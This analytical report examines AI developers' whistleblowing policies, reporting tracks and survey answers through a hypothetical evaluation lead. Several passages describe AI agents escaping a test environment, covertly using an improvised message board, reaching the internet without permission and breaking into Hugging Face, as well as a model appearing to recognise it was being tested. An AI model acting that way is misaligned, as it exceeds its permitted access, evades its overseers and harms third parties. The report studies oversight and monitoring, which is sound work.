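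The channel also covers promises that Anthropic made voluntarily. For example, an employee could use it to report that the company had shared a complete Risk Report with only 50 people, even if no regulator would be interested.

AIWI's first assessment was mostly favourable. It called the policy partial because Anthropic had kept its broader policies private, but noted that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a document without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. AIWI was also encouraged by Anthropic's promise to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews. It hoped Anthropic would also publish how many reports it receives and what happens to them, which would be a first for an AI company. AIWI said it was judging Anthropic's openness and had not yet evaluated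 the quality of the system.

Those figures would be valuable, but a fall in substantiated reports could mean either that Anthropic was keeping its promises better or that it had made fewer promises it could be caught breaking. The company's leaders propose and approve changes to the framework, so the people the channel is supposed to hold to account also control what it covers.

Anthropic could fix part of this without widening the channel. It could let staff send feedback on Risk Reports anonymously, protect them from retaliation for it, and promise a written reply to any serious objection. Executives could still disagree with the evaluation lead, but they would have to explain why.

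## OpenAI's separate track for AI safety concerns

OpenAI's staff can report that a model is dangerous without alleging that anyone broke a rule, a kind of concern that Anthropic keeps out of its noncompliance channel. But OpenAI reviews these reports less formally than it investigates misconduct, and it mainly checks that the right people made the decision.

### The 2024 policy

OpenAI's first published policy listed AI safety among the subjects that staff could raise, but only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI treated complaints about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, as a separate category and referred them to the teams responsible for the subject.

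The evaluation lead's complaint about a weak test would have fallen into that category. The lead could have sent it anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline that had been open since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). The complaint would probably still have gone to the people who had run the tests or approved the release. They had no deadline for replying, and OpenAI offered feedback only case by case. The company also asked staff not to conduct their own investigations, a request that is difficult to follow for someone whose job is to investigate models.

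### What staff can report since January 2026

On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced this document with a 13-page policy. OpenAI now defines an AI Safety Concern as any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society", a definition that easily covers the lead's complaint. The policy's examples include emerging risks from new capabilities, insufficient safeguards against known risks, and gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

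OpenAI sets no minimum level of harm, so the category is about as broad as the "risk-related concerns" of the Right to Warn letter. To be protected from retaliation, a reporter needs only a reasonable belief that the concern "needs to be further addressed", so the lead would not have to show that the release was likely to hurt anyone.

The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to OpenAI, which seems to include outside firms it hires to test its models. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects them.

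OpenAI still prefers staff to settle most disagreements by talking. It asks anyone who dislikes a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most arguments at work, but it would not help the lead much, because the lead might accept that the executives meant well and listened but still think their reasoning was unsound.

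The January version still appeared to be current in July 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced a revision. The table of contents lists a revision history, but OpenAI left that section out of the published copy.

### How the two tracks differ

Under the same policy, OpenAI handles Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns in very different ways.

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
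| Definition | Conduct that violates law, regulation or OpenAI policy, or creates a health and safety risk in the workplace | A good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm |
| Channel | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Preferably normal discussion at work; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Who reviews it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject matter experts; no conflict check mentioned |
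| Timetable | Acknowledgement within 2 business days as a target; normally an update within 30 days | No dates; Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended |
| Possible outcomes | A finding on whether a violation occurred, possible discipline, changes to policies | A finding that the appropriate people have made or are making the decision, or escalation to senior leaders or a safety committee |
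| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |

OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an AI Safety Concern, but it treats *intentional* violations of its AI policies as Misconduct. Suppose an employee reports that a team released a model without a test that the framework required. This counts as Misconduct if the team skipped the test on purpose. If the team forgot, the report may get only the lighter review, even though Anthropic promises to investigate reports of this kind. The employee often won't know whether the omission was intentional, and it might take an investigation to find out.

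A violation of law counts as Misconduct whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It states that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. So an accidental breach of a legally required commitment might lead to a full investigation, while an accidental breach of a voluntary one might not.

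### What Compliance decides

When someone escalates a safety concern, Compliance tries to determine whether "the right decision makers" are making or have made the decision "based on sufficient information". After consulting subject matter experts, it may either conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people have been involved, or take the matter to someone more senior. OpenAI states in the policy that this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

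The review could work well when important information has not reached the people in charge. For example, an engineer might find that users can easily trick a new model into writing attack code, and then learn that nobody told the executives approving its release. Compliance can make sure the executives find out. The executives may then delay the release without anyone having to prove that a colleague did something wrong.

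If the executives already know about the attack code and have decided that the risk is acceptable, Compliance can close the matter without judging whether they are right. This restraint is defensible, since compliance officers are poor judges of technical risk. But the engineer wanted to know whether the release was safe, and Compliance would have answered only that the right people had considered the risk.

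The outcome closely resembles the 2024 category for business or policy decisions. OpenAI used to send these complaints straight to the responsible team. Now Compliance first checks that the appropriate people are involved and know enough, and it can escalate to more senior people if not. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than the new definition suggests.

### The evaluation lead's report

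The lead has already tried the normal channels, since the executives heard the objection before approving the release. The next step would be Compliance or the Integrity Line.

OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can exchange messages with the person through the line. But the lead may be easy to identify, because few people know how many attempts the testers gave the model and the lead has already complained about it to senior executives. In 2024 OpenAI explicitly prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 policy does not include that prohibition, though the company may have kept it elsewhere.

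Compliance would then ask whether the executives had enough information, and this is where the lead has the strongest case. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and that it considers the "methodological robustness" of test results when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the executives saw the scores but not the number of attempts, or never read the output in which the model seemed to recognise the test, the lead could argue that they decided with too little information. A good report would list everything the executives had not seen.

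In the hypothetical, however, the executives read the results and heard the lead's criticism. Compliance could reasonably close the review after finding that the right people made an informed decision.

It could also escalate the concern to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends whether risks are acceptable. The group can consult independent experts when it assesses a proposed release, which might be very useful to the lead. The group itself is less independent. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that, under the company's original framework, the chief executive appointed its members for year-long terms. If the group had already recommended this release, the lead would be asking the same people to reconsider.

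The board's Safety and Security Committee would be more independent of the executives, but Compliance decides whether to involve it "as appropriate", and OpenAI gives no criteria for that decision. The policy gives the reporter no direct route to the committee and no appeal if Compliance closes the case. It doesn't prohibit the lead from writing to a director, but it also doesn't require the director to reply.

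The lead could also go to a government authority without telling OpenAI first. The company mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues", although SB 53's protection for such reports has limits. Taking the test results to the press would be much riskier. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

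A colleague in Ireland might have a stronger position, because OpenAI's appendix for that country lists actions that endanger health, safety or the environment among the "relevant wrongdoings" under Irish law. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a report of such an action would get a formal investigation.

### OpenAI's reasons for the lighter process

OpenAI gives two reasons for handling safety concerns differently. Resolving them can be "a high context endeavor", so it is often best to discuss them with the people doing the work during research or a launch. Safety concerns can also rest on good-faith disagreement, so some employees will remain dissatisfied however carefully the company listens.

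The need for context justifies consulting experts, but it does not justify skipping a check for conflicts of interest, because the people who know most about a release usually worked on it or approved it. If a compliance officer asks them whether the tests were adequate, they will probably say yes. An expert from another team would need longer to understand the tests, but would have less reason to defend them.

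Good-faith disagreement is a sound reason not to discipline anyone, and it explains why OpenAI can't promise that the lead will win. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI sets no deadline or why it doesn't promise to give the lead its reasons. Written reasons might be especially useful in a dispute between honest experts. For example, if the executives think more attempts would not have changed the result, the lead could propose an experiment to find out.

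The policy's breadth is a better defence of the light process, though OpenAI doesn't mention it. Formal investigations could also discourage researchers from voicing doubts if a technical objection led to interviews and a report to someone's manager. These are reasons to keep an informal route for most concerns. OpenAI could still promise a fuller review of concerns about the most severe harms. Its Frontier Governance Framework already describes these as including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

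OpenAI's experience in 2026 also shows the risk of relying on ordinary discussion. In July, its models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the attack.

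This episode partly supports the design of the safety track. The leaders lacked information that others in the company had, and Compliance is supposed to look for that problem. But someone would have had to file a concern. About six weeks passed between the first sighting and the July response, and a review with no deadline might not have finished in time.

### AIWI's assessment

AIWI published its first assessment of the new policy two weeks after the policy appeared. It had earlier reviewed the 2024 version with outside experts and sent the results to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision, so it is hard to know how much AIWI influenced the change. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the result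 the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company.

The three critical improvements were a bigger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the new timetable. AIWI thought the role for Compliance only partly resolved its worry about the legal department, whose duty is to protect the company, and that the new category partly fixed a confusing scope. It gave the timetable more credit, but OpenAI sets it out only in its procedure for Misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern can't cite it, so the overall score makes the safety track look better than it is.

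AIWI also noted the lack of an appeal, and it could not tell how independent Compliance was from the legal department and the executives. That independence matters a great deal for the safety track because Compliance runs the review and decides who else hears about the concern. A compliance officer who reports to an executive might find it hard to tell the board that the same executive had approved a release on too little information.

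OpenAI did not word its promise of protection to make it clearly legally binding, or warn staff that it might be voluntary. It also did not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could let it withhold records from someone who made a report and then sued for retaliation. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

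AIWI could not find in the document several steps that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter, but it accepted that OpenAI might take them in practice. It praised the company for opening the anonymous line to all staff, when the law requires such a channel only for certain safety employees.

OpenAI does not say in the policy whether it tracks how well the system works or reports on it to the board, staff or the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many safety concerns Compliance receives, or how many it closes because the right people had already decided. The second figure would be especially useful, because if Compliance closed nearly every case that way, staff would have little reason to use the channel to raise concerns about a decision executives had already made.

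AIWI warned that well-informed insiders might avoid the channel unless OpenAI dealt with these problems. Trust probably became harder to win in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). AIWI's Karl Koch took the dismissals as evidence of the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

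### The reviewers after the Preparedness reorganisation

Compliance needs expert advisers, and for catastrophic risks the obvious source was the Preparedness team. Under OpenAI's original framework, that team evaluated the models and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed its work. In December 2025 the company was looking for a new head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

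In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides appear to agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so they may disagree mainly about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

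OpenAI never mentions the team in its Raising Concerns Policy, so the formal route for a safety concern stayed the same. Compliance still consults unnamed experts and can still go to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. But a compliance officer with a question about a biological test may now ask the leader responsible for biological risks, who may well have overseen it. The other research leaders report to the same head of safety. That does not necessarily make their advice less independent than before, since members of a single team would also have shared a boss.

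The new arrangement could work less well for concerns that span several subjects. Constantin pointed out that no single team now had a complete view. If a model can recognise tests, as the evaluation lead suspects, its results may be unreliable in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but each leader might see only a small anomaly. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could consider the anomalies together, but someone would first have to tell them that the anomalies were related.

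OpenAI has since expanded its other safety procedures, which might help the lead with part of the complaint. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to clarify when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must act on it, and who has the authority to halt or restart a run. When its monitoring systems raise one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September the company also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses cases of models behaving in ways it did not intend. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), it released six reports of such behaviour at the same time and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

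These procedures are best suited to reporting something a model has visibly done. The lead could use them to report the output in which the model seemed to notice it was being tested, and might get a quicker answer than from Compliance. The lead would still have to use the Raising Concerns Policy to complain that the testers allowed too few attempts and too little time.

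## What Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers disclose

Most other developers publish much less about their reporting policies than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Much of what outsiders know comes from a Future of Life Institute survey that asked companies to describe their own policies. Four of the five companies that have answered its question about scope said they accept reports of safety concerns that involve no violation. Their published documents often don't confirm this.

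### The survey

The Future of Life Institute sent a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing to the eight companies graded in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI (the developer of Grok) and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to reply. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply either.

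In one question, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly covered. The options were violations of law, violations of the company's safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, misleading communications about AI capabilities, and "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". The evaluation lead's complaint about a weak test fits the last option. In the published answers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all ticked that option. xAI ticked only violations of law, which would leave out even a breach of its own safety framework. Z.ai chose "prefer not to answer" and skipped the whole set of questions.

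The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and added the French developer Mistral. Meta answered for the first time and ticked all five options. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked the same options as before. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reported no changes since the previous year, when Z.ai had given no answers. xAI did not respond this time, nor did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

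### Why a ticked box is weak evidence

The answers are self-reported, and the companies know that the institute's reviewers will consider them when grading. The answers don't look careless, since xAI admitted to a narrow policy and OpenAI left the option on misleading communications blank both times. But some don't match the published text well.

When OpenAI said in 2025 that its policy explicitly covered concerns about conduct that breaks no rule, it was still using its 2024 policy, which accepted AI safety reports only about violations. OpenAI may have meant the separate category for concerns about business decisions, which staff could raise through the same hotline. Its statement became clearly accurate only in January 2026, when OpenAI adopted its broad definition of an AI Safety Concern.

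OpenAI also rated itself generously on whether its policies protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. It chose the survey's strongest answer, "full", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law, which would not cover disclosures to journalists.

Anthropic ticked all five options in both years. Its published policy covers only noncompliance with its safety framework, so its tick for other safety concerns would have to refer to an unpublished internal policy. In the 2026 survey, Anthropic wrote that this internal policy "broadly covers potential violations of law, company policies, and our standards". An employee might argue that a reckless release violates those standards, but would still have to present the concern as a violation.

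The institute's scores for policy quality, which run from 0 to 10, have the same problem. In 2026 it gave Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, although OpenAI had published its policy and the institute relied on survey answers for Google. A company can apparently score as well by describing a private policy as by publishing one for critics to examine.

Even an accurate tick doesn't show what happens to a report. OpenAI's policy now covers the lead's concern, but Compliance can close the matter after finding that the right people made the decision. Another company could tick the same box whether it formally investigates the report or files it and takes no action. Someone at the company also has to decide which concerns are "credible", and that person may have approved the release.

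### Google's code of conduct

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct. The institute did not accept the code as a public whistleblowing policy. Fortune reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, nonetheless cited Google's transparency about its policy as an example of progress.

In the code, Google tells staff to report suspected violations of the code or any other company policy through a helpline run by its parent company, Alphabet. They can report violations of law there or to a government agency. Anyone with a misconduct concern about the chief executive or another very senior executive can also write to the audit committee of Alphabet's board, anonymously if they prefer. This would bypass the executives who approved a release, but the lead isn't accusing them of misconduct.

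Parts of Google's code invite broader concerns. Google urges staff to speak up if they think the company "may be falling short of our commitment" or isn't serving users well. But it promises protection from retaliation only to people who report, or help investigate, a possible violation of the code, Google's policies or the law. Alphabet's helpline page refers to "unethical, illegal or irresponsible acts". The lead could call it irresponsible to release a model after weak tests, although Alphabet presents the page as a place to report misconduct.

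Google does ask staff to report workplace safety risks to Google Security immediately, even when no rule has been broken, but its code has no similar instruction for an employee who thinks a model is dangerous. Google's internal policies may fill this gap. The company told the institute that it also has several internal policies covering whistleblowing, and one of them may justify the tick.

### xAI and Meta

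xAI's public promises briefly went further than its survey answer. In the version of its safety framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that employees could anonymously report "nonadherence" to the framework, with protection from retaliation. It added that they had whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Nobody has to break a rule to create an imminent threat, so this was a narrow kind of danger standard. It might not have helped the lead, because a model that has passed a weak test can be dangerous without posing a threat that anyone would call imminent.

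Six months later both statements were gone. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) mentions neither whistleblowers nor retaliation. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of critical incidents, alongside automated monitoring and public comments on X, but doesn't say whom employees should tell or how it would protect them. xAI may have moved its promises into an internal document, and its staff keep any protection the law gives them, but they no longer have a public commitment to cite.

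Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to its personnel and summarises it in its public code of conduct. When the survey asked companies with private policies why they kept them private, Meta described its policy but gave no reason.

Meta also told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a separate protocol for AI. Staff would be able to report noncompliance with its safety framework, anonymously if they chose, and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The wording about danger closely follows California's SB 53 and doesn't require a violation, so the lead could report under it if the feared harm were large enough. But all reports would ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, and the lead might well be objecting to a release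 that one of them had approved. Meta was still working on the protocol, so its ticks may partly reflect planned measures.

The institute considered Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable but thought the company's treatment of critics undermined them. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir about working there. Meta then obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. A Meta researcher thinking of objecting to a release would probably have heard of the dispute, even though it wasn't about a dangerous model.

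### The "Publish Your Policies" campaign

Outsiders could check most of these answers if the companies published the underlying documents. In July 2025 AIWI launched the "Publish Your Policies" campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The Future of Life Institute also supported the campaign.

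AIWI asks for two levels of transparency. At Level 1, which AIWI treats as the minimum, a company publishes its policy, including whom and what it covers, how investigations work, how long they take and whether employees get rights they can enforce. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well its reporting system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how many people who made reports later left the company.

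The best argument for Level 1 comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know about their company's system or did not understand it, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. People who talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be warier of their employers than most, but wary employees most need to be able to read the policy without anybody noticing.

Level 2 would be unusual in AI but not elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing. AIWI also cites research at George Washington University on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This suggests that a high number of reports isn't a bad sign, though executives may worry that it would look like one.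 The research doesn't prove that reports prevent fines, since a well-run company might both encourage reports and stay out of trouble.

The campaign is only about openness. A company could reach Level 1 with a policy that excluded every concern that didn't involve a violation. The evaluation lead would then know not to use the policy, but would otherwise be no better off.

By late 2026 the campaign had produced modest results. OpenAI had published its policy before the campaign began, and Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. That month, AIWI counted Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, four of the six companies it tracks, as publishing no policy or only fragments of one. None of the four appears to have published a full policy since. No company had reached Level 2, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its index a zero for measuring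 how well their reporting systems work.

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, even though AIWI had offered to help it both before and after the launch. Koch declined to name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. The public accounts all seem to come from AIWI, so outsiders can't identify the company or judge its complaint. Transformer reported that AIWI had also approached the company's employees about internal channels, which may have prompted the letter. Even so, a legal threat is an odd response to a request for a document that, as AIWI points out, contains no trade secrets.

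### Whether most policies cover only violations

The nine companies in the 2026 index offer mixed evidence on whether most AI companies' reporting policies cover only violations.

| Company | Survey answer on safety concerns that may break no rule | What its public documents invite people to report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm |
| Anthropic | Covered | Potential breaches of its safety framework |
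| Google DeepMind | Covered | Mainly suspected violations of Google's code, its policies or the law |
| Meta | Covered | Concerns under its code of conduct; full policy private, AI protocol in development |
| xAI | Not ticked in 2025; no reply in 2026 | "Employee escalation" of critical incidents, without details |
| Alibaba | No reply | Violations of law, its code of ethics or related policies |
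| Mistral | No reply | "Potential issues or fraud concerns" |
| Z.ai | Declined to answer | No public policy found |
| DeepSeek | No reply | No public policy found |

This evidence doesn't show that most of the nine companies have policies that concentrate on violations. The published texts of Anthropic, Google and Alibaba do, but those are only three of the nine. Four companies say their policies cover more than violations, and outsiders can't disprove what Google DeepMind and Meta say about their private documents. Outsiders also can't tell whether Z.ai and DeepSeek have a policy at all.

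There is much stronger support for the narrower claim that OpenAI is the only one of the nine companies with a published policy that plainly accepts reports based on a judgment of danger, even when nobody has broken a rule. An evaluation lead at Google DeepMind or Meta would have to check the company's internal policy for similar wording. If it wasn't there, the lead could at least show the compliance department the company's survey answer and ask what it was based on.

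## The unheeded warnings and the dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Two episodes that came to light in the autumn of 2026 suggest that OpenAI's staff still found it hard to raise concerns about danger, even though the company accepts such reports more explicitly than any other developer in the 2026 index. Executives had set aside a warning about how the company monitored its newest models, months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers who, it says, had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs.

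### The emails to executives

Two employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September, in a story that The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said the company added no further safeguards afterwards, according to Yang's (2026) summary of the story for the Chinese news site DoNews.

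Months after the emails, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them. He added that the company had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. His statement fairly describes the policy OpenAI adopted in January. But the two employees did not lack channels, since they had already reached people who could change the tests.

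Current staff and outside security researchers told the Times that the exchange was typical of a company that did not put security first. Yang reports that several outsiders had found flaws exposing employees' messages, source code and users' chats, and that OpenAI at first paid little attention. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately. The critics' accounts are weak evidence of how common such exchanges were, because people who are content with their employer's security have less reason to call a newspaper. The emails are much better evidence that this exchange took place.

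### Whether the warning alleged a violation

As the Times described it, the warning was a judgment about risk. The employees thought the monitoring was inadequate, and they don't seem to have accused anyone of breaking a rule. Their complaint resembles the evaluation lead's concern over what a test shows about a model, but they doubted that anyone would notice what the models did during the test.

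The same facts might have supported a violation report. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards at two capability levels, High and Critical. For a model rated High in cybersecurity that the company uses heavily for its own research, these include protection against the model deceiving or working against its developers. If the newest models had reached that level and the missing monitoring was part of the required protection, OpenAI was breaking its own rules.

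Assuming the employees wrote after the new policy took effect in January, their warning fitted the track for AI safety concerns almost perfectly. An accidental breach of the framework would have belonged there too, but an intentional one would have counted as misconduct. Someone who learns that a safeguard is missing and goes ahead anyway to meet a release date can't easily call the omission an accident. So if a rule did require the monitoring, the executives' reply may have turned a safety concern into an allegation of misconduct.

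Few people writing a worried email would think of this, and they would have little reason to, because OpenAI encourages staff to start with ordinary discussion, as these two did. To get even the lighter review, they would have had to go to Compliance or the anonymous hotline after the executives turned them down.

### What a formal review could have changed

Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. OpenAI staff told the Times that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions. If executives at that level had read and answered the warning, Compliance could have closed the matter quickly.

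It might have found more by asking the executives what monitoring they believed was running. If they thought somebody was watching the agents when nobody was, they made their decision based on bad information. The question matters because of reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI about these reports in August. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them.

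A misconduct investigation would have gone further. The investigators would have had to establish which safeguards the framework required, who knew they were missing and who decided to continue. Even if they had found no violation, the company would have had a written account of the gap, which someone could have given to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

It is harder to say whether any of this would have stopped the attack, because some of OpenAI's monitoring worked. On 27 June a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). A month earlier, an internal team had also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI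 conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". More alerts would have achieved little if staff had kept letting the test continue.

A later experiment gives the employees' view better support. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live incident, because the people who built the monitors knew what kind of attack to look for. Still, 30 hours is plenty of time to switch off a test, and the result suggests that the two employees had identified a gap that OpenAI could have narrowed.

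The most useful result of a review would probably have been a rule about who has to stop a test when an alarm goes off. OpenAI wrote rules of this kind after the attack. It might have written them before June if a reviewer had taken the emails seriously and asked what happens when the monitoring finds something.

These facts alone don't make the executives' decision reckless. They may receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and monitoring takes time. But the reported reply included only a reason for hurrying, not evidence that the tests were safe. Even under the lighter review, someone could have pointed out that nobody had answered the employees' question.

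### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

The breach also started an argument about whether OpenAI had broken its own framework. The attack was carried out by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model that it used only internally. OpenAI's technical report describes the internal model as the main driver. OpenAI had promised that if any model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

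According to the definition OpenAI restated in August, a model reaches the level if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Several outside experts thought the models had qualified as Critical, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, reached the same conclusion from a plain reading of the text. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the attack fell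 short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnson also saw that OpenAI could disagree, because the flaws the models used may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. If they didn't, the models arguably did not cover "all severity levels". The other part of the definition avoids this problem, but someone has to decide whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the attack was really new.

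OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the standard, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. In its first disclosure, it had also promised to take the results to the Safety Advisory Group. In August OpenAI said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but could not rule out Critical for its forthcoming Astra model, which had played no part in the breach. These statements did not cover the internal model. In September Casar was still asking how OpenAI had classified the models involved, when, and who had done it.

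Suppose that in late July an OpenAI researcher believed the internal model was Critical and reported that colleagues were still developing it. An investigator could easily confirm that OpenAI had promised in writing to halt and that the work had continued. But the promise applies only if the model had crossed the threshold, and the investigator would have to choose between experts who read the same evidence and the same sentence differently. Even though the report alleged a violation, its outcome would depend on a judgment about what the model could do.

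OpenAI and its critics had a similar argument in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company had failed to put the required protections against misalignment in place. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. The models in the July attack reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

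The February dispute is relevant to the two employees' emails. If their warning came before any model had shown that kind of independence, OpenAI could have answered that the framework did not yet require the protection they wanted. The employees would still have been right about the danger, though they might have misread what the framework required.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards. A worried researcher could have avoided part of the problem by complaining only about whether anyone had classified the internal model before the test began. Dated records could settle that question, so an investigator could check a report of a missing or late classification without first deciding what "Critical" means. Such a report would not help if OpenAI had classified the model on time and the researcher thought the classification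 was wrong.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A clearer definition of Critical would make violations easier to prove, but a higher threshold would permit some conduct that now violates the framework.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

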